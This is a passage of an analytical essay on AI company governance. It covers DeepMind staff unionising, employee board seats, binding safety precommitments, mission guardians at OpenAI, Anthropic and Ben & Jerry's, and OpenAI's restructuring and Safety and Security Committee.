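A union gives staff another kind of formal power, and the most advanced attempt to unionise at a leading AI company is in London. In April 2025, about 300 Google DeepMind staff there were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (Christy, 2025). They were unhappy about reports of sales to the Israeli military. A broader campaign at Google's British offices had started over layoffs, reorganisations, pay, and the company's handling of complaints and discipline, according to Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*.

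In May 2026, soon after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, the CWU and another union, Unite, formally asked DeepMind to recognise them. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98% of those who voted among the CWU's members at DeepMind had backed the request. There had been no vote of the whole staff, so this figure shows that union members wanted a union. The organisers had four demands:

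- an end to the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries
- the return of an old company promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms
- an independent ethics oversight body
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds

Management turned down voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson described the rejected request as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". None of the four demands is about pay, hours or holiday, so the wording was probably deliberate.

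*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was near. Its account comes largely from two anonymous supporters of the union, who said management had first argued that unions were undemocratic, and now maintained that staff could bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts to work on. Meanwhile, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google had opened its British offices to recruiters from a third union, Prospect, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

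Management has the stronger case on what the law guarantees. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition*, guidance from the tribunal that can force an employer to recognise a union, confirms that compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays. It also leaves employers and unions free to agree on more. But without such an agreement, the organisers could win the ballot and still have no legal right to discuss military contracts. They would have to secure such discussions through pressure, as Google's staff did before they had a union.

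The ballot would be a weak guide to what the workforce thinks. For applications made since 30 October 2026, the union needs only a majority of those who vote. The organisers hope that more than half the staff will take part. If 600 of 1,200 staff voted, the union could win the right to bargain for everyone with 301 votes, about a quarter of the workforce. That is a normal way to choose a bargaining agent, but the result would be poor evidence that DeepMind's staff had rejected a contract.

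Of the four demands, the right to refuse work is the easiest to defend and perhaps the most likely to succeed. It resembles an ordinary term of employment and rests on an engineer's claim to a say over what she must build. Google could usually give the work to somebody else, so staff could not use the right to decide policy unless a great many of them refused at once. The ethics body would do more for outsiders, provided its members could see the contracts and publish what they found.

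### Why American companies rarely have works councils

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is an obstacle for an American AI company that wants a German-style works council. In the 1920s and 1930s many employers set up "company unions" they controlled to keep independent ones out, so the Act forbids an employer to dominate a labour organisation or support it financially. It defines a labour organisation broadly enough to include any committee of employees that exists even partly to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or working conditions.

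In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board applied the federal ban on company-dominated labor organizations to Electromation, a small manufacturer in Indiana that had set up committees of staff and managers to discuss issues such as absenteeism and pay. The board ordered the company to disband them. Congress voted to relax the rule four years later, but President Clinton vetoed the bill. A company can still hold staff meetings, run surveys and collect suggestions, but it cannot create and pay for an elected council that negotiates with it over working conditions.

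A council that discussed only whether a model was safe for the public would probably be lawful, because public safety is not a condition of employment. But the two subjects overlap. If members asked that nobody be punished for refusing to work on a weapon, or that the testing team get more time before a launch, they would be discussing working conditions. A careful company would limit such a council to advice about models and leave everything else to managers or an independent union. Even with an independent union, an American employer generally has no duty to bargain over what it sells.

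### A seat on the board

Staff and investors have asked for employee directors at the big technology companies several times. When some 20,000 Google employees walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, they demanded an employee representative on Alphabet's board, among other things, but Alphabet did not appoint one. In 2019 and 2020 Microsoft's shareholders voted down proposals for a report on putting employees on its board. Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 Accountable Capitalism Act would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of every American company with revenue above $1 billion. It never came to a vote, but today it would also cover OpenAI and Anthropic. At DeepMind, one researcher told Nolan that a union might restore staff's lost leverage by winning a place in ethics or deployment reviews "or even on the Alphabet board". Those asking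 for a seat have given very little detail about how it would work.

Delaware law would allow an employee-elected director, as Anthropic's special class of shares for its trustees shows. Suppose an AI company has seven directors, and its charter creates a single extra share that elects one of them, pays no dividend and cannot be sold. A trustee holds the share and must vote it as employees decide in a secret ballot, with one vote each. Ordinary shares would work badly for this because the employees with the most money at stake would get the most votes. Other shareholders could not remove the director without cause, and they could not amend the charter to abolish her seat without the trustee's consent. They might still be able to abolish it through a merger, unless the charter also covers mergers.

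Delaware law gives every director the right to inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to the job, so an employee-elected director could read test results that most of her fellow employees are not allowed to see. The other directors could still leave her off the committee that decides on releases, so the charter should give her a seat on it. She could propose delaying a release, ask the testing team to appear in person, and have her dissent recorded in the minutes.

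A single employee-elected director on a board of seven could block almost nothing. Her vote would be decisive only when the other six split three to three. A Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so she could force the others to meet and hear her out by withholding her consent, but they could then outvote her.

Like the other six, she would owe her duties to the company and its stockholders rather than to the staff who elected her. If nine in ten employees demanded the release of a model she thought dangerous, she would have to vote against them, and they could replace her at the next election. She could not defend her vote by sharing the test results, because directors must keep board business confidential. A single long term would make it easier for her to follow her own judgement, but staff would have few ways to hold her to account. Because her manager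 would report to the chief executive, she would also need at least the job protection that German law gives works council members, who are shielded from ordinary dismissal during their term and for a year afterwards.

An employee-elected seat would be easier to add at some companies than at others. At Anthropic, the trustees could keep their majority by electing four of the seven directors. At OpenAI, only the nonprofit parent may appoint directors, so an employee seat would require either the consent of California's attorney general or a promise from the nonprofit to appoint whomever the staff chose.

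A bolder version would give the employee director a veto only over loosening the company's safety framework. This is legally possible in Delaware, where a charter can give one director more voting power than the rest. The director might trade the veto for something else the staff wanted, or use it to stop the board from fixing a rule that had turned out to be useless. Staff who wanted faster releases could also elect someone who would never use it. But they could not use the seat to force the release of a model that the other directors had decided to hold back.

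## The case for safety commitments that a majority cannot overturn

A director who could veto any loosening of the safety framework might save a safeguard that almost everyone else in the company wanted to drop. People who would resent such a veto in a town council may still want one in an AI company, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt do not work for the company and have no vote in it.
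2. Nobody could undo some of the harm.
3. People who decide under pressure, with money at stake, judge worse than people who wrote a rule earlier and in calm.
4. Some safety commitments should therefore bind staff, managers and investors alike, even when most of them want to be free of the commitments.

The argument supports precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance so that later temptation or pressure cannot change the decision. The premise about calm gets the most attention in the literature on precommitment, but it is the weakest of the three, and the argument probably doesn't need it.

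### People without a vote

Governments normally protect the public from companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives two reasons, taken from Hart and Zingales, why that may not be enough. Regulators never catch everything, and some harms are much cheaper to prevent than to repair. For example, a power station that avoids burning coal does more good, at less cost, than removing the pollution from the atmosphere later. Similarly, a company that sees a danger in its own model can act before anyone outside knows there is a problem.

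If a company's staff voted unanimously not to repay a bank loan, the company would still owe the money, because the bank took no part in the vote. Suppose a company promises the public that it will not release models with certain abilities until it has certain safeguards, and governments hold off from regulating because they believe it. A staff vote to drop the safeguards then seems morally much like the vote not to repay the loan. The public usually has less legal protection than the bank, though, because it has no contract to enforce.

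The comparison is imperfect because a bank can forgive a loan, but eight billion people cannot meet to waive a safeguard that has become pointless. Someone must be able to release the company on their behalf, and a regulator or an attorney general is a more natural choice than the company's own employees.

Outsiders also stand to gain from AI. A patient waiting for a drug that a better model might help to find has no vote either, and she may die if the drug is delayed. So this premise supports rules that serve outsiders' interests, which will not always be the most cautious rules. Outsiders did not choose the mission guardians either, and when a board picks its own successors, its claim to represent humanity rests only on its own judgment.

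### Permanent harm

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, no later majority can recall them, because anyone may have copied them. If the company wrongly holds a model back for three months, it loses three months of sales, but a later majority can still vote to release it. It therefore makes sense to ask for more evidence before publishing weights than before delaying a release.

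The premise that some decisions cannot be reversed covers fewer decisions than people sometimes suppose. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, so only the harm done in the meantime is permanent. The premise therefore applies to published weights, to poor security around a model that thieves could copy, and to abilities that would let one user kill a great many people. It hardly applies to a chatbot that flatters its users, which may be a serious fault but can be fixed.

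Delay can also have permanent effects, for the patient and for a careful company that never regains its lead. A delay is worth having only if the company uses it to learn something, because after three months without new tests the board knows no more than it did before.

### Ulysses and his crew

The standard image of precommitment comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story famous among political scientists. The abstract of his *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) describes the traditional idea of precommitment as a decision made calmly to prevent later ones made in passion. Many writers have explained constitutions in the same way. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000; online edition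 2009) quotes Spinoza on the kings of Persia, who were worshipped as gods but could not repeal an established law.

AI companies can predict fairly well when they will be tempted to break their safety commitments. A rival will announce a launch, a tender offer will be due, or the staff will have finished a model they are proud of and want people to use.

In an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc repeats a question he asks his students about the story: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? In the poem, they know because he warned them exactly what he would say. Directors face a harder decision, since employees who ask them to lift a safeguard may be feeling the temptation or may have learned something new. One way to tell is to ask whether the people who wrote the rule expected this plea. Anybody would have predicted "A rival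 is about to overtake us," so it should count for little. Directors should look into a claim like "The test in our framework does not measure the danger," because it is new information.

Elster himself came to doubt much of the standard picture. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) examines how Europeans and North Americans have written constitutions since the 1780s. Elster argued that rules meant to last should come from calm discussion, but that countries nearly always write them during a crisis, such as a revolution, a lost war or the collapse of a regime. Without a crisis, people have little reason to settle their differences, and often they produce no constitution. Sweden was an exception in 1974, when it adopted a constitution without a crisis after two commissions and almost two decades of work.

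Safety frameworks also seem not to have been written in calm. Anthropic adopted its first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT had set off a commercial race. The premise that such rules are written in calm can still hold in a weaker form, if the authors were less exposed to the temptation the rule guards against than the people who later want to drop it. Someone who writes a rule about dangerous models before the company has one to sell probably meets that standard.

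Some of Elster's advice for constitution-makers would suit companies. He wanted a specially convened assembly to write the rules, so that its members would not be designing their own powers. He also suggested waiting between adopting a constitution and bringing it into force, to weaken short-term and partisan motives. If changes to a company's safeguards took effect only six months after the board approved them, nobody could gain much by loosening a rule for next week's launch.

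Elster's other doubt was about who gets bound. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (Elster, 2000), he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind by telling him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) raises the democratic version of the complaint, asking why rules ratified two centuries ago should have such power today and why a minority should be able to block a change.

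An engineer who joined an AI company in 2026 might likewise ask why a rule from 2023 should bind her. She has a weaker complaint than a citizen, since she could read the rule before taking the job. A better answer is that the duty to outsiders never depended on staff agreeing to bind themselves. The law forbids factory owners to poison a river whether or not they ever agreed to the ban. If the danger is real and falls on other people, a safeguard may bind staff who never accepted it and would vote against it today.

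### Rules that turn out to be wrong

The people who write a rule early know less than the people who have to follow it later. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. A board member contrasted the more flexible new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

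Much of this revision was presumably sensible, since nobody in 2023 could have known which tests would matter three years later. The pause pledge is a harder case. Anthropic dropped it mainly because the danger depends on what every developer does, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. This problem was foreseeable. In a forum discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter quotes an earlier essay that had already raised the worry that only responsible developers would keep such commitments. A precommitment is meant to hold against this kind of argument about competitors. The argument may still be correct, so the problem of work moving elsewhere needs separate treatment.

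The objection supports making safeguards slow rather than impossible to loosen. A company could require published reasons, a waiting period and the consent of someone outside the company before loosening one. It could also write the exceptions in at the start. If the company believes a pause makes sense only while rivals are at least six months behind, the rule should include that condition, because the same exception will look like an excuse if the company adds it later.

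### Guardians who do too much

Someone has to enforce a commitment that nobody inside the company can vote away, and that person may be hard to control. The Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter develop this objection in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They argue that mission guardians may do too much. They also agree that guardians can do too little, which is the usual complaint, because they give way to investors, founders and employees with shares.

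Investors can replace an ordinary director and use profit as a rough measure of her work, but nobody outside can replace a guardian who chooses her own successors. Nor can anyone reward her for achieving a mission as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Fried and Reiter call such people "agents without principals". If a guardian hurts investors but advances the mission, the arrangement has arguably worked. They worry about what they call double trouble, in which she harms the investors and sets back the mission as well.

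The paper finds only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have mission-minded owners but no outside investors to override. A trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, but each owner relies on its company's profits to fund its charitable work, so it mostly wants what investors want.

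Ben & Jerry's was known for progressive politics when the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. To secure the deal, Unilever accepted a board of eleven, nine of whom would choose their own successors. The board had authority over the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The two sides kept their quarrels private for about twenty years.

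In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law did not allow the licensee to serve Israel while refusing the settlements, so the decision in effect meant leaving Israel. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. Unilever faced lawsuits in two countries, and its market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by permanently giving him the business in Israel and the occupied territories, which allowed him to continue the sales the board had decided to end.

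Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman. In their account, the directors nearly wiped out the investors, apparently in part for the sake of safety, but Altman returned to run the company and most of the directors left. The researchers best known for caution, among whom they count Sutskever and Murati, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk.

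They do not expect OpenAI's present directors to repeat it soon, because most of them are new, rivals have caught up, and key engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. But they think the risk grows over decades, because nobody can foresee who the later guardians will be or what they will care about. They favour an investor override like Anthropic's, while granting that it also makes guardians less able to protect the public. They say they cannot determine whether society is better off with fully protected guardians at OpenAI.

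### How far the two cases go

The claim that guardians harmed investors is fairly convincing for Ben & Jerry's, but the claimed size of the harm is less convincing. Unilever published disappointing financial results at about the same time as the boycott announcement, as Fried and Reiter note, so nobody can say how much of the $10 billion loss the announcement caused.

The claim that the guardians defeated their own mission is weaker. Unilever controlled enough of the business to transfer the Israeli operation without the directors' consent. If the directors had been able to stop the transfer, the sales would have ended as they wished, so this half of the double trouble came from having too little power, or from misjudging how much they had. Fried and Reiter concede in a footnote that the directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding, in which case they did not fail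 by their own standards. The directors also won concessions in a later settlement, in which Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

These guardians have since come to look even weaker. Magnum, which took over Unilever's ice cream brands in 2025, set a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' terms, which removed Mittal and two others. More directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight board members had gone by January 2026. In August a federal judge dismissed most of the directors' lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) explains that the merger agreement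 gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, though they may still challenge the new rules on who can serve.

Ben Cohen, one of the founders, blames the owner instead of the guardians. He accused Magnum of destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticising President Trump (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*, 2026). Magnum maintained that the brand was still a bold voice for social justice. After the ruling, Cohen said the dispute was about whether Ben & Jerry's would go on taking stands "that not everybody agrees with" (quoted in Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

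OpenAI fits the theory less well. Whether the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Altman would have stayed then too, and Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. Murati described her own concerns as being about management. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the same week as proof that guardians are too weak against staff and suppliers who want profits. Both accounts fit the facts, because the directors had enough power to start the crisis but not enough to win it. The directors at Ben & Jerry's were in roughly the same position. The cases are good evidence against giving guardians legal authority that they cannot use in practice, but they do not show whether guardians should have less authority or more support.

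The record of these three arrangements is too short to show whether they fail too often. Two public breakdowns among three companies seems damning, but the arrangements have operated for about 35 years combined, 25 of those at Ben & Jerry's, and two breakdowns in that time seems tolerable.

Fried discloses that he has given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper covers, but he does not say which conflict or which side hired him. The paper cites filings from both sides at Ben & Jerry's, but it firmly supports Unilever's position on the main contested point, whether a boycott fell within the company's historical mission. None of this refutes the argument, but it is a reason to check the Ben & Jerry's story against other accounts before basing a general rule on it.

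The concern about a guardian's discretion is still a good one. Under OpenAI's current charter, directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and Fried and Reiter expect such issues to arise in a great many AI projects. A guardian with such a broad mandate could go far in pursuing her own enthusiasms. She would have much less room to do so when enforcing a rule that forbids releasing a model until outside testers have tried and failed to get instructions for a biological weapon from it. People who want binding commitments should therefore prefer narrow rules with a guardian to enforce them, although narrow rules go out of date fastest.

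### A rule that nobody inside supports

Directors cannot run safety tests or guard servers themselves. If the whole workforce thinks a commitment is foolish, testers may look less hard for problems, managers may describe a new model as a minor update to avoid a review, and someone may interpret the commitment so that it never applies.

How much employees' unwillingness matters depends on what the rule requires. The few people who control a release can hold back a model with little cooperation from anyone else, but good testing needs hundreds of hours of honest effort from people who want to find faults. A prohibition is therefore much easier to enforce than a duty to investigate when employees are unwilling, though outside testers can do part of the investigating.

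A company can also recruit people who accept the rule, provided it tells applicants about it plainly. That helps only if the rule stays in place long enough for them to rely on it. But a board that has to impose every safeguard on a hostile staff will probably fail, because some employees will leave and do the work for someone else.

### When staff can take the work elsewhere

Suppose a board finds a model dangerous, and the staff threaten to build the same thing for a less careful owner. The board chooses whether to hold firm or give in, and if it holds firm, the staff choose whether to stay or move. Let *g* be the expected harm to the public if the board gives in, *h* the harm if it holds firm and the staff stay, and *m* the harm if it holds firm and they move. If *p* is the chance that they move, holding firm reduces the risk when

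(1 − *p*)*h* + *pm* < *g*.

If *m* is larger than *h*, this is the same as *p* < (*g* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*). The table applies this to four situations with invented numbers.

| Situation | *g* | *h* | *m* | Holding firm reduces risk if the chance of a move is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff could rebuild only part of the work | 10 | 2 | 8 | anything up to 100% |
| Staff could rebuild it all under a slightly laxer owner | 10 | 2 | 14 | below 67% |
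| The new owner would drop other safeguards too | 10 | 2 | 34 | below 25% |
| Rivals will soon release a similar model anyway | 10 | 9 | 14 | below 20% |

When *m* is smaller than *g*, the board should hold firm even if every employee is sure to leave. The decision therefore depends heavily on what the staff can take with them. They take their knowledge, but they leave behind the weights, computers and test data, unless their new employer already has rights to those. In November 2023, Microsoft already had such rights to much of OpenAI's technology. If the dispute at OpenAI that month had been about a dangerous model, the board would have been near the third row.

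The fourth row represents Anthropic's argument about its pause pledge, that a pause would shift the harm to competitors even if no engineers changed jobs. Fried and Reiter make the same point about guardians, arguing that companies without them will rush to take up any profitable work that companies with guardians abandon. The argument is sound when rivals are close behind. But a company with a nine-month lead can pause for most of that time, and if the law binds all developers equally, *h* falls back towards 2.

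Directors can easily overestimate the chance that staff will leave, because people who want something have a reason to exaggerate what will happen if they do not get it. Elster gives an example from the 1787 convention that wrote the American constitution. Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith", then added that he did not mean to intimidate anyone. Elster observes that bargainers often rephrase their threats as warnings in this way. An employee who tells the board that "people will leave" is doing something similar. Once the decision is final, she has less reason to leave, because leaving can no longer change it and she would give up her team and perhaps some of her shares. Directors should therefore try to estimate what staff would do after losing the argument.

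A rule that the directors cannot waive makes use of this. Staff gain nothing by threatening to leave if the directors cannot give in, so they will make fewer threats. But if the staff really would leave, the rule also removes the directors' last chance to stop them. Such rules are safest where *m* is low, and a board can lower it before any dispute begins by refusing licence terms that would let an investor carry on without it, and by planning to publish alarming test results so that no new owner could claim not to have known about them.

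Giving in also does harm that the table does not include. Staff who have won once by threatening to leave will expect to win again, so the true *g* is higher than the harm from one model.

### Majorities in both directions

Most of the staff may want to stop the launch of a model that has passed every test in the safety framework, although defenders of binding commitments usually imagine a majority that wants to go faster. If commitments always override majorities, the directors can cite the framework and launch anyway. If the majority always prevails, the staff can stop this launch, but they can also abolish the framework next month. Someone who sides with the staff only when they ask for caution is expressing a preference about outcomes, and still needs a principle that justifies treating the two cases differently.

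A company may treat a majority that wants to remove a safeguard differently from a majority that wants to add one, as long as it applies the same principle to both. One possible principle is that nobody inside a company may, on their own authority, expose outsiders to serious and permanent harm. Removing a safeguard often does this, while adding one usually does not. The principle also works in the unusual case where caution is the dangerous choice. If a model could find and repair flaws in hospital software that criminals were already exploiting, and most of the staff wanted to hold it back, the delay would expose outsiders to harm. The staff's wish for another safeguard should then carry no special weight.

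This points to a one-way rule, under which staff can trigger a halt or a review but cannot waive a safeguard. OpenAI already has something like it at board level. The terms it agreed with the attorneys general, which Fried and Reiter quote, let its Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The quoted terms mention no power to approve a release that the thresholds forbid.

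A company could let any five members of the teams that test a model, or a tenth of all employees in a secret ballot, stop a release for two weeks by naming a specific danger and giving their evidence. The safety committee would have to examine the claim, decide, and answer in writing. The halt would then lapse unless the committee extended it. The committee could still let the launch proceed, so the board would not have to obey its staff, but nobody could rush the launch through before the committee had examined the claim.

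The most obvious drawback is false alarms. Suppose one release in 20 is dangerous, and staff would halt 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 releases, they would stop four of the five dangerous models and nine or ten of the 95 safe ones, so about 70% of the halts would be mistaken. If each halt cost $50 million, the mistaken ones would cost about $120 million for every dangerous model stopped. That is worth spending to prevent a biological weapon but not an embarrassing chatbot, so the rule should cover only severe harms. Committee members would also find it hard to stay careful after seeing that most alarms were false.

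Staff could also use the power strategically. A halt in the week before a big launch would give strong leverage to anyone who wanted higher pay or the end of a military contract. Fried and Reiter accuse the Ben & Jerry's directors of using their power to block Unilever in this way, to extract money for causes they favoured. Requiring evidence of a specific danger and forbidding a second halt on the same grounds would both help. But neither measure would stop a determined group, because every model has flaws and the group could always find a new one.

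Managers who know that a safeguard will be very hard to remove may adopt fewer safeguards, or word them so vaguely that they rule nothing out. Useless safeguards would also accumulate if nobody could remove them. The scheme therefore needs its slow route for loosening a rule, which requires published reasons, a waiting period and outside consent. Without that route, a company would be better off with safeguards that its board could change.

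The one-way rule would not have settled the dispute over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. The dismissal neither added nor removed a safeguard, yet both sides believed that the company's safety depended on it. A rule about releases does not establish when a board should dismiss a chief executive or when the staff should accept that decision.

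## How protected boards and written commitments have held at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that somebody has the power to stop them from releasing a dangerous model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a simple way to check such a claim. The company should name the person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, publish a number that somebody else can measure, and point to a stop it has used or tested under independent observation. If it has never used or tested one, it should say so.

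The test is harder for boards to meet than for managers, because Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person and boards decide by vote. A committee could perhaps satisfy them by publishing how each member voted. They also warn against simply counting stops, since a company that stops often may be vigilant or may do poor work earlier on. They would rather know how many decisions changed after somebody objected. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they might gain if companies kept more records. The questions are still sensible, and a company can answer them without slowing down or revealing what its models can do.

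### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept part of its control

In December 2024, a year after the old board's defeat, OpenAI proposed having a new public benefit corporation run the whole business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and spend its money on health care, education and science. Under this plan, nobody whose first duty was to the mission would have had a say over releases.

Former employees joined the opposition to OpenAI's restructuring. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, was one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, whose first open letter went to the attorneys general in April 2025. That month, twelve former employees also filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the restructuring would encourage OpenAI to cut more corners on safety. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

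The attorneys general probably mattered more than the letters. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware opened her review in October 2024, six months before the first letter. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the new plan to "engagement and prompting" by her and Rob Bonta of California. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who worked on the campaign, also gives some credit to public pressure.

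The former employees had no vote and could not threaten to quit, so they could only help persuade officials who had power. That position is weaker than the one staff had in 2023, but more durable because it does not depend on the company needing them. It would last even if AI took over their old work.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after accepting 20 conditions. It had signed California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) the day before, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

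Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says that the nonprofit managed the business outright before the restructuring. Now it controls safety and security decisions and chooses the company's directors, but those directors may weigh profit against the mission on other matters, such as lobbying. The nonprofit also lost the right to govern AGI, which OpenAI had explicitly reserved for it. The campaign called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission but substantially better than the first proposal.

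Its members cared most about the condition that directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. In a follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2026) explained that this matters largely because it bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests in those decisions.

### Who can remove OpenAI's directors

Only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors. Both the foundation and shareholders can remove them, but shareholders need a two-thirds vote and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

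The foundation held 26% of the common shares at the restructuring. To remove a director it supported, the holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote together (66.7 / 74). Removal will become easier if OpenAI issues more shares to raise money. If that reduced the foundation's stake to 10%, about three-quarters of the other shares would be enough. The foundation would still choose the replacement, so shareholders who removed a director for being too cautious could not install a less cautious one.

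Employees who hold voting shares now have a lawful way to help remove a director, which they lacked in 2023. The gain is very small and does not extend to the foundation's own board. None of the conditions Jennings announced protects the directors from another mass threat by employees to resign.

A more serious weakness is that the foundation and the company have almost the same directors. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions required a second director who sat only on the foundation's board within a year. Not For Private Gain warned that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to dismiss company directors means nothing, since they would have to dismiss themselves. The conditions also include annual training on the directors' duties in each role, which seems a modest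 remedy.

In 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, which is about as forceful as a board can be. They had the legal authority to do so, but he was reinstated within five days. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a critic named Weissman who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, which is not quite right given the dismissal.

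The foundation's own finances may also lead it to favour faster releases. It holds a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias decisions about releases. The concern is reasonable, but the effect on any single decision is probably small. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 17% a year, and a three-month delay would hardly affect that unless it made OpenAI lose its place among the leading companies. The foundation's 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, seems a stronger incentive because its value changes with every launch.

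### The committee that can block a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has four members, according to 80,000 Hours. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive, including information about safety and security. The committee can halt a release or require the company to add safeguards.

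OpenAI would find it difficult to abolish the Safety and Security Committee quietly. The committee must remain part of the foundation, and the company must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the foundation's rights. The attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine such a transaction. Senior executives must be available to meet them every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees must be available twice a year. In principle, the attorneys general could go to court if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, and Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

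The extent of the committee's powers is harder to establish. Under the agreements, they must be consistent with earlier practice. OpenAI set out that practice in a September 2024 document, which it had not published when the restructuring closed. Not For Private Gain asked for the document's release and pointed out that part-time directors cannot check the work of thousands of employees without their own full-time staff and outside experts. It also called on the attorneys general to insist that the committee write down its reasons when it makes each important decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar record, made before the company acts.

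No halt ordered by the committee has become public. The committee may still have had an effect, because managers may fix a problem once they know it will ask about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that bank supervisors use their mild powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest one. But outsiders cannot tell whether the committee works quietly or does nothing. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing how many releases changed after the committee objected.

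The committee has less power over the rules than over individual models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations on severe risks, lets senior managers and an internal Safety Advisory Group propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Important changes go to the committee "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The document does not require the committee to approve them. So managers could loosen a threshold, and the committee's remedy would be to block the next release that relied on it.

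OpenAI had also left itself room to loosen its rules. In April 2025 it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", Fortune (2025) reported. It promised to confirm first that the risk had actually changed, and to disclose any adjustment publicly. OpenAI at least stated the exception in advance, but a careless rival, over whom the board has no influence, can now set off a change in OpenAI's safeguards.

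### What OpenAI has actually stopped

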